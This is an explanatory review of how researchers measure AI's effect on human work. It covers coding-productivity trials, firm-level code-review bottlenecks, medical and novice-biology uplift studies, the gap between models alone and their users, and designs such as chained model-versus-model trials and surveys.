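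Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same 95 software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. According to Engineering Enablement's summary, 84% said in both surveys that AI had improved their productivity. The share who said it had worsened their experience of work in at least one respect rose from 14% to 27%. Most of the worsening was in their ability to concentrate without interruption. The steady answers about productivity are evidence that the benefit does not wear off quickly, although developers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster when it had not.

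### Later costs in review and maintenance

A trial that ends when someone finishes a task leaves out the work that the task creates for others. Suppose a change to a program takes its author 60 minutes and a reviewer 15. With AI, the author needs 40 minutes but the reviewer needs 25, and one change in five later needs a 30-minute repair, which adds an average of 6 minutes. A trial that times only the author would show that AI reduces the time by 33%. The reduction is 13% if the trial also counts the review, and 5% if it counts both the review and the repairs.

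When AI was allowed in METR's first trial, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes that reviewers requested, compared with 9 minutes when it was not. This difference could be due to chance. The trial did not count the reviewers' time or repairs made months later.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines what happens after the code is written. Its data cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and include about 300 million events, such as code submissions, completed tasks and meetings. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not. If pull requests rise from 100 to 130 a week at an adopting firm and from 100 to 107 at the others, the estimated effect of AI is 23 of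 the 30 additional requests.

The method assumes that, without AI, the adopting firms would have followed the same trend as the others. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption often depended on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms than others for reasons unrelated to growth. The assumption would fail if firms about to expand tended to adopt AI early.

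AI agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The increases from simpler coding assistants were between 5% and 12%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. The number of tasks that firms marked as resolved once the code was in use did not clearly increase, and for agents the researchers could rule out an increase larger than 12%. The tasks also did not seem to have become longer, a change that could have hidden a rise in output.

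Code review became a bottleneck after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. According to Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, an earlier version of the study with data from about 500 companies had found no sign that code quality was suffering.

These results do not rule out a gain in output of several percent. They also average over everyone at an adopting firm, including engineers who rarely used the tools. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern with different data. Agents that work alongside developers increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases of finished software by only 20%. A short trial that measured lines of code would have greatly overstated the gain in software that people could use.

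Data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests on new code, are consistent with a bottleneck but are weaker evidence of its cause. O'Reilly reports that test runs rose by 59%, while activity on the main version of the code, which teams release from, fell by 7% for the median team. The share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. There was no comparison group without AI.

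Maintenance problems may take longer to appear. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey argues that teams can gradually lose their understanding of a program when they accept AI-written code without studying it, which makes every later change harder. Her argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much harder those changes become.

The bottleneck in review could also be temporary. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas describes a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity often falls at first when firms adopt a major new technology and rises once they have reorganized around it. To ease the bottleneck, a firm might train more reviewers or let AI check routine changes. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when many firms had only recently started using agents, so their estimates may describe organizations that were still learning to use them.

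## The gap between what a model can do and what users get from it

Even people who have used an AI model for months may get less from it than it can deliver. They leave out information the model needs, ignore good suggestions and never try some of its features. Researchers can measure the shortfall by giving the same task to the model alone and to people working with it.

### Three levels of performance

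The same model can perform a task better or worse depending on who is using it. Specialists who test the model on its own, trying to get its best performance, refine the prompt, supply every relevant document, turn on useful tools and allow plenty of computing power. Skilled users do some of this in their daily work. Trial participants, who may have started using the tool that week, often do very little of it.

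Suppose an insurance company tests decisions on 100 old claims with known correct outcomes. Its handlers decide 70 correctly without AI. Trial participants using an AI assistant decide 72 correctly, and handlers with a year of practice using it decide 85. The model alone decides 90 correctly when an engineer gives it the complete files. The trial would show a gain of 2 claims in 100, although practised users already gain 15 with the same model.

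On a written task, anyone who gives the model the whole question and copies its answer should do about as well as the model alone, and a skilled user who corrects some of its mistakes should do better. The model's own score is therefore a rough minimum for what people could achieve with it. Physical work has no such minimum. For example, a model can't handle laboratory equipment, so a high score on written questions about an experiment doesn't show how much the model would help someone carry it out.

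### Models alone and people using them

Some of the clearest comparisons come from medicine, where researchers can give doctors and a model the same written cases. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to +8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand.

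Physicians who used language models more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points from GPT-4, with an interval from −7 to +16, and the others gained nothing. This pattern is what one would expect if skill mattered, but the interval is too wide to establish that it did.

The gap was much larger among the general public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

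Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. Access to the models made no clear difference to the course of action people chose.

These models were old by the time the results appeared, but a gap also exists with a newer one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, since updated) reports a randomized study from April 2026 with 101 physicians. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below frontier models working alone.

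The improvement may be due as much to the task as to the newer model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those who had GPT-4 also scored higher than those who didn't. They too were asked how to manage a patient rather than what the diagnosis was.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for computer-based biology problems. It tested 57 people with little or no biology experience on eight sets of questions and tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models from mid-2025 raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%. On three of the four tests with scores for experts, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet. But the models usually scored higher on their own than the novices did using them.

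| Study | Task | People using models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 76% | 92% |
| Bean and colleagues | Naming a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 94.9% |
| Bean and colleagues | Choosing a course of action | under 44.2% | 56.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
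| Zhang and colleagues | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is the clear exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is most valuable on open-ended problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions posted in full online. The models alone also answered the short questions from a plain prompt, while participants could consult several models and a research tool that searched the web. The scores for models alone may therefore be well below what they would have been with better prompts and tools.

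In the medical studies, the comparison may favour the models. The model's 92% score in Goh and colleagues' study depended on clinicians having already selected and summarized the facts of each case. Wu and colleagues scored plans on completeness, using an automatic grader that often treated an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A physician can lose marks for not writing down a follow-up visit that seemed too obvious to mention. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect how much people write rather than how well they decide.

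### How good answers get lost

In Bean and colleagues' study, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario. Transcripts of the models' conversations with participants show that they did so in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the model gave its advice, and by at least another 34 afterwards. This split is approximate, because some participants may have thought of a correct condition themselves.

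Much of the loss that occurs before a model gives advice comes from users leaving out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of it. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

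The loss after the model gives its advice is partly due to users' difficulty in telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Telling users to trust the models more would not have solved this, since most of these suggestions were wrong.

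In Wu and colleagues' study, even physicians, who should be better judges of medical advice, often submitted plans that omitted appropriate actions GPT-5.4 had recommended. When they used the model, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, those plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Physicians who sent more messages did no better.

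Too much trust can also do harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both the gain in accuracy and the false reliance. Among Zhang and colleagues' novices, 83% tried to check the models' answers, yet those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Deferring works when the model is right more often than the user, as it usually was on those tests, but it would be a bad habit for a maintainer who knows a program better than the model does.

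These losses are avoidable in some settings. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians saw the model's candidate diagnoses without having to write a prompt. Their scores improved, and the differences between junior doctors and specialists disappeared. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* was a randomized trial with 68 students. Those who could use a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Nearly all the students had used language models before, which may have helped.

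### Unused features and computing effort

Many models give better answers when they do more computing on a question. Much of this computing goes into generating reasoning tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model produces while working towards its answer. Users can often choose how much reasoning to allow, but many don't change the setting or ask only simple questions.

In METR's early-2025 trial, developers used some of Cursor's best features, including its agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed and its chat on 48%. But Becker and colleagues note that normal use of Cursor rarely samples more than a few thousand tokens from a model. They thought the developers used Cursor about as well as they themselves did, so the trial was a fair test of ordinary use, but not of what a model can do when people try to get the most out of it.

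One stronger approach would have been to run several attempts at each task and have another model pick the best. If a model succeeds on 40% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%

The real gain would be smaller because the second model will sometimes pick a bad attempt and because failures aren't independent. More attempts don't help on a task the model always fails, and GPT-5 always failed many of METR's tasks.

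Becker and colleagues did not test this approach, so nobody knows how much time it would have saved. They also point out that low token use can't explain why their result differed from earlier trials, because programmers in the trials that found gains also used few tokens. Low token use could still explain part of the gap between the results of all these trials and what the models could do.

According to OpenAI data, the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user. Power users here are those above the 95th percentile of use, and the typical user is the median paying customer, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Token counts measure computing effort rather than benefit, and someone who mainly wants recipes has little reason to use more.

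Researchers can remove some of this variation by choosing the settings themselves. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study of people trying to reproduce published research results. Everyone in its AI condition used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4 at the "extra high" reasoning setting. Participants still had to decide what to ask, so their skill could affect the result.

Some of a model's usefulness comes only after other people build tools around it. In an article for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run a large biology trial, estimates that this could take months. A trial that begins soon after a model's release can miss that usefulness even if every participant is skilled.

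### Active Site's trial with 153 novices

Righetti's trial is an unusually detailed record of how beginners use AI over a long period. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it between June and August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, with no one to teach them the science.

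All participants received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks.

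| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the full group, although the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Participants with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are sequential, so a participant who gets further in a task is counted at every step they complete, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the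 Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62.

The effect may have been small because many participants didn't use the models well. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Each participant's total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Four hours of general training may not have been enough to teach people how to get expert help on an unfamiliar subject.

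However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This may be partly because people who were struggling asked for more help. The comparison also measures how much people used AI, not how well they used it. Righetti says more data are needed to know whether uploading images helps. The 40% figure doesn't establish that people failed because they ignored the feature, only that many ignored it.

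The barrier may instead have been physical skill, which text conveys poorly. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. The largest difference between the groups was in growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was in analysing sequences and choosing materials. The models often made mistakes in both, and it is unclear whether better prompts would have corrected them.

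The trial was also too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, so two more successes with AI would have put the AI group ahead. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

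Low statistical power is enough to explain why the trial's main comparison showed no benefit, however participants used the models. The results make a very large effect unlikely, which surprised many experts, and the individual tasks most plausibly suggest a modest benefit. The trial can't distinguish poor use of the models from the limits of the models themselves or of written advice. To do that, researchers would need to randomly assign some participants to much better training with the same models.

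### Full capability or ordinary use

People disagree about which level of performance should count. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI can already do and the value organizations get from it (Fortune, 2026). On this view, trials often disappoint because participants make shallow use of a powerful tool. Righetti similarly argues that a safety trial whose participants learn slowly could lead people to underestimate what a model makes possible.

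The technology analyst Benedict Evans sees talk of a capability gap as a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet meet a clear need. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that if people use a chatbot only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea that its customers could get more from what they already pay for, but other evidence also supports it. The medical studies compared models working alone with people using the same models, and the people sometimes did much worse. A ten-minute lesson also improved law students' results, which is evidence that some of the gap comes from how people use AI.

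Evans's argument is strongest when applied to economic effects, which depend on what people do with a tool. If people need a year of practice to use it well, an estimate of those effects should include that year. A high score for the model alone also doesn't show that the job contains many tasks like the ones in the test.

Which of the two views to use depends on what someone wants to predict. The gain of 2 correct decisions in 100 is a better starting point than the model's score of 90 for predicting the hypothetical insurance company's output next year. If the company is considering training its staff, it needs the figure for practised users. A safety evaluator has to consider what a determined, well-equipped user could do.

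The gap between a model's benchmark score and its users' results varies, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score won't reliably predict those results. Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models on matching scenarios. Conversations with simulated patients, played by another model, predicted the human results only weakly.

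### Agents that need less from their users

Agents can do some of the work needed to get good results from a model when users don't do it themselves. A chatbot usually depends on its user to paste in the relevant code, but a coding agent can find the code itself, so a short request hurts the result less. An agent can also use far more computation on a task than a brief chat would.

Other models can take over some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had models revise or combine medical recommendations from other models. Teams with models from different companies did better than a single company's model reviewing its own work, apparently because they shared fewer mistakes. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

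Users still have to choose the right task, say what they want and decide whether the result is good enough. An agent also can't look up knowledge that exists only in a maintainer's memory.

Delegating work to agents reduces the need for skilful prompts, but it may also increase the differences between users. OpenAI reports that Codex produced 64% of the text, measured in tokens, that its business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. The heaviest-using tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Agents generate a lot of text, so those firms didn't necessarily gain 8.3 times as much. Still, the gap suggests that the results of trials with agents will depend heavily on how much work participants are willing to hand over.

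## Trial designs that keep up with new models

METR's late-2025 experiment gave unreliable results largely because many programmers wouldn't do half of their work without AI. In a pilot published on November 30, 2026, METR instead gave everyone AI and randomized which model each person used.

Participants each had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data). They used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about four months apart. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight. They were therefore about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4), taking 45% less time to reach the same result.

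A task like this has no natural end, because someone can usually make a script a little faster. The pilot therefore compared how long people took to reach the same result, and the ratio depends on which result the researchers choose. If the Fable 5 group had taken 3 hours to match what the other group achieved in 4, the ratio for that earlier result would have been only 1.3. The hours include only active human work, so the 1.8 measures the saving in labour, not in waiting time or computing costs.

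### What the design gains and gives up

Nobody in such a trial has to work without AI, so people who depend on it have much less reason to refuse to take part. They also can't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, because the researchers set the task. Since everyone does the same work, one group can't end up with harder tasks by chance, as may have happened in METR's first trial.

A trial that compares two models can also hide from participants which treatment they have. That would reduce the influence of their expectations, which is hard to do when one group has no AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin hid a treatment in this way from 50 specialists in causal inference. All of them analysed data with an AI agent, and a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured at each decision. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose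 the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Hiding a model's identity would be harder. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) describe the first Fable as powerful but slow and hard to understand, so an experienced user might well recognize it.

The main drawback is that the pilot doesn't include work done without AI, so it can't show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. A ratio of 1.8 means only that they work 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 left them no faster than they were without AI, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast as they were without it. If Opus 4.6 had already tripled their speed, Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times as fast.

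It also covers only one task. A computer can check a script's running time, and models do better on work that can be checked this way than on work that requires judgment. The 1.8 may therefore overstate how much Fable 5 speeds up research as a whole, which includes choosing questions and interpreting ambiguous results.

Fable 5 already had successors when the note appeared. Parrott and Shipper had reviewed Fable 5.1 on September 1 and found it more powerful than Fable 5. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the next version on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. But METR could update its result by running a similar trial that compares Fable 5 with a later model.

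### Chaining the ratios

If each trial compares a new model with the one before it, the ratios can be multiplied into an index, much as statistical offices link yearly price changes. With invented ratios for three successive upgrades, from model A to model D:

index = 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.8 = 3.24

A task that takes 324 minutes with model A then takes 270 minutes with B, 180 with C and 100 with D. No trial has to compare A directly with D.

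On a logarithmic scale the ratios add, and so do the variances of independent errors:

log(index) = log r₁ + log r₂ + log r₃

standard error of log(index) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃²)

Suppose each ratio's confidence interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.3 to the estimate multiplied by 1.3. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262, and √3 × 0.262 is 0.454, which corresponds to a factor of 1.57. The index of 3.24 then has an interval from about 2.1 to 5.1. After 12 such trials, the factor would be about 2.5.

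Random errors partly cancel, but a bias that runs in the same direction in every trial compounds. If participants' enthusiasm for the newest model inflates each ratio by 10%, the index will be 33% too high after three trials.

At least one trial must include an unaided group to connect the index to work without AI. It is best run early, while people still agree to work without the tool, but its error affects every later value. METR's first trial found a speed ratio of 0.84, and the returning developers in its second had a ratio of 1.22. Multiplying each by 3.24 gives 2.7 and 4.0, although neither trial used the same task or model as the invented chain.

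The way researchers average their results can also break the chain. In this invented example, models A and C are equally fast on both tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |

From model A to model B, the speed ratios on two tasks are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. From B to C they are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25. Multiplying the averages gives 1.56, which implies a 56% gain from A to C, even though C is no faster than A on either task. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios, gives the correct answer of 1. Dividing total times also gives 1, provided every trial uses the same tasks.

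Chaining also fails when the tasks differ between trials. A ratio of 1.5 on debugging and one of 1.8 on data analysis don't multiply into a gain of 2.7 on either task. METR's measure has a related problem even on a single task. The pilot measured how soon Fable 5 users reached the eight-hour result of Opus 4.6 users. The next trial would measure how soon users of a later model reached the eight-hour result of Fable 5 users, which is a better result and probably harder to improve on. Multiplying the two ratios gives the exact overall gain only if the newer model saves the same proportion of time at every level of performance.

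A fixed task can also become too easy. Once several models bring the script close to the fastest time the hardware allows, the measured ratios approach 1 even if the models keep improving. Researchers would then need a harder task, and would have to test at least one pair of models on both tasks to see whether the tasks give similar ratios. They also need the older model to remain available for each new comparison.

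### Costs of the alternatives

Other designs reduce different errors, and most make another problem worse.

| Design | Error it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Changes in the AI during the trial | The provider has to cooperate, and the model ages |
| Trials every six months or continuous recruitment | Outdated results | Permanent staff and funding |
| Staggered rollout | Artificial tasks and refusal to work without AI | The comparison ends when everyone has the tool |
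| Randomizing people instead of tasks | Withheld tasks and effects that spread between tasks | Many more participants |
| Short, well-paid experiment | Refused and withheld work | Higher pay and no evidence on slow changes |
| Training before the trial | Inexperience with AI | Participants who differ from ordinary users |
| Analysis of transcripts | Missing data on work that people give to AI | No group without AI |
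| Survey | The delay and expense of a trial | Answers that may be badly wrong |

Fixing the model version prevents mid-trial updates from mixing two treatments. The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted providers to guarantee a version for the length of a study and to identify every change in its configuration. Providers could keep old versions in a restricted research environment without offering them to the public. This would also preserve the older models required for chaining. It would not make a single trial's result more current, because a six-month trial of a fixed version ends with a model at least six months old.

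### Trials on a regular schedule

In his article for METR, Righetti argues that a trial for every new model is infeasible and proposes running in-depth trials, like Active Site's biology trial, about twice a year. Developers would still run benchmarks on each model, and the trials would show how well benchmark scores predict what people can do. For safety decisions, he adds, this approach works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

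Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. That falls between Righetti's estimates for two major biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks can be reused, but Righetti notes that models beat most of them within months, which narrows the difference in yearly cost. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and once the participants are in place, it is straightforward to give some of them another model. Righetti considers skilled staff, especially people who can organize such a study, scarcer than money.

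Active Site published its results about six months after its last laboratory session. With that delay, even if a trial ran every six months, the latest available result would always be between 6 and 12 months old. Frontier models' time horizons currently grow between 3-fold and 10-fold over that span. Faster analysis would help as much as more frequent trials.

Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and observe them as new models appear. Comparing people who joined in January with those who joined in June would not separate the effect of better models from the effect of users' greater experience. Researchers could separate the two by continuing to assign some newcomers to an older model. Each new model would then have a comparison group from the same months, and the ratios between successive models could be multiplied to estimate the improvement across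 several models.

### Rollouts and natural experiments

Companies often introduce AI tools in stages because they can't give everyone access at once. If the order is random, those still waiting form a control group at little extra cost, as in the Copilot trials, and staff don't have to give up a tool they already rely on. One of the specialists told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of such rollouts. However, the comparison with staff who don't have the tool ends when the last group gets access, so it can miss effects that take a year to develop.

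Sometimes an outside event changes which AI model people use when a researcher couldn't. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, describes how Yining Hua of Harvard studied one such event. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and developers who had used it went back mostly to Claude Opus 4.8 until July 1. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 other developers, using public pull requests that named the model.

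Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five model upgrades in 2026, covering 1,208 developers. Weekly merged pull requests rose by 2.4%, too little to distinguish from no change. This analysis is weaker evidence than the shutdown because developers chose their own models.

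These results measure something different from the 1.8-fold speedup in METR's pilot, so the two may not conflict. Merging a pull request means adding its changes to the main code, and developers merged their own pull requests in about 95% of cases. A developer might finish the same pull requests in half the time without changing the share merged. The older model also differed from the one in METR's pilot, and 19 days may be too short for people to take on more ambitious work. Hua suggests that the older model could already do most of the tasks people gave to agents.

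If so, a hard research task would show the advantage of a new model sooner than a developer's ordinary work would. An index built from such tasks would rise faster than output at most companies. Hard tasks may be more relevant to AI research, but someone would have to check how much time researchers spend on them.

### People, pay and training

Randomizing people instead of tasks keeps participants from withholding tasks from the trial or carrying over habits from work with AI. But Paskov and colleagues describe how effects can also spread between people, for example when coworkers share what they have learned from a model. Researchers may then have to randomize whole teams or offices.

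The price is a larger sample, because lasting differences between people no longer cancel out. If σₚ² is the variance in log completion time between people, σₜ² is the variance between one person's tasks, and each person does m tasks, then the number of people needed for the same precision grows by a factor of

(σₚ² + σₜ² ÷ m) ÷ (σₜ² ÷ m)

With invented values of 0.16 for people, 0.64 for tasks and 16 tasks per programmer, the factor is 0.20 ÷ 0.04, or 5. A trial that needed 16 programmers would now need 80. This assumes that AI has about the same proportional effect on everyone.

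After its second experiment, METR (2026) considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which more people might complete as instructed. Paying 50 people $150 an hour for eight hours costs $60,000, far less than a long laboratory trial. But as AI improves, unaided work becomes more expensive relative to work done with AI. At the same hourly rate, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without it. Comparing two models avoids the cost of unaided work.

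Training all participants beforehand brings the result closer to what practised users would achieve, but the trial then no longer measures what an ordinary company would gain from handing out licences. The specialists also suggested testing people's skill with AI at recruitment and randomizing separately among beginners and experienced users, so that each condition gets a similar mix. Researchers can then report a result for each group, although each estimate will be less precise.

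### Transcripts and surveys

Researchers can use records of conversations with AI to update part of an old trial. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND to re-examine the transcripts from Active Site's trial. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given novices incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

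This is evidence that the novices' lack of skill was not the only reason for the trial's weak result, and obtaining it required no new participants. But the method updates only the model's side of the conversation. Better advice might have led a novice to ask different questions, and a novice given a correct protocol may still be unable to carry it out, so the accuracy of the advice alone is not enough to calculate a new laboratory success rate.

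Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover work that trials leave out. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. It asked how much AI changed their speed and the value of their work. The two changes can differ if AI leads people to take on work of little value.

The median answer was a 3-fold gain in speed. Three questions about value gave medians between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. For one, respondents estimated how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, an employer would have to hire instead. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027.

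There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Programmers in METR's first trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their completion times by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who benefit from AI may have been more interested in responding. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. Two of them had public work available, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

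Surveys may be more useful for tracking how AI's effect on work changes than for measuring how large it is. If people overestimate the effect by the same factor each year, that factor cancels when one year's answer is divided by another's, but nobody knows whether the factor stays the same. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their answers for 2027 match what they predicted. It also suggests asking managers, who may be less optimistic about the value of others' work.

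Respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR proposes making such questions more realistic by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Respondents would then have a reason to answer carefully, and researchers could turn part of the survey into a trial by comparing the work of those who lost AI with the work of those who kept it.

### Practitioners' advice and proposed standards

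Much of what researchers learn from running these trials is unpublished, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed specialists about it. They contacted 53 in July and August 2025, and 16 agreed to take part. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two researchers independently sorted each transcript into themes. The specialists discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Most of the specialists worked in the United States. Only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss much of what companies learn from their own rollouts.

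The paper lists nine challenges and rates how far each is specific to language models.

| Challenge | How specific it is to language models |
|---|---|
| Measuring realistic tasks | Familiar problem, now more frequent or severe |
| Choosing what the control group may use | Familiar problem, but usual remedies fall short |
| Recruiting the right people | Familiar problem, now more frequent or severe |
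| Differences in skill with AI | Familiar problem, but usual remedies fall short |
| Keeping the AI system the same | New problem |
| AI use or knowledge spreading to the control group | Familiar problem, but usual remedies fall short |
| Participants' expectations | Familiar problem, but usual remedies fall short |
| Documenting the study | Familiar problem, now more frequent or severe |
| Applying results to other models and dates | Familiar problem, now more frequent or severe |

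Refusal to work without AI is not listed separately, although it undermined METR's experiment only months later. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the problems may have changed since the interviews.

The nine solutions include fixed versions, natural experiments and ways of dealing with differences in skill. They also include standard control conditions, later reanalysis of the data, AI tools that speed up the research itself, and security arrangements for sensitive studies. Specialists suggested lending control participants restricted laptops or blocking websites to keep them from using AI. An "amnesty" after the study would let people admit without penalty that they had used AI, so researchers could exclude their data.

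The remaining proposal, a shared library of tasks, would address the main weakness of METR's pilot. Several organizations could contribute tasks and test each new model on a sample of them, including some that require judgment. Successive trials would then be comparable without depending on one script. The library's owners would have to add tasks regularly as models mastered the older ones, and keep all the tasks out of training data.

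*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns this kind of advice into 33 guidelines. They follow five principles: the four types of validity, and transparency about what the researchers did. Researchers can use the guidelines to plan a trial or to judge someone else's. The guidelines include keeping the model version fixed and checking whether participants follow the rules about AI use.

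They also set a stricter statistical threshold for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the commonly accepted 0.05. A trial then needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. METR's 19% slowdown would not meet this threshold, since its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03.

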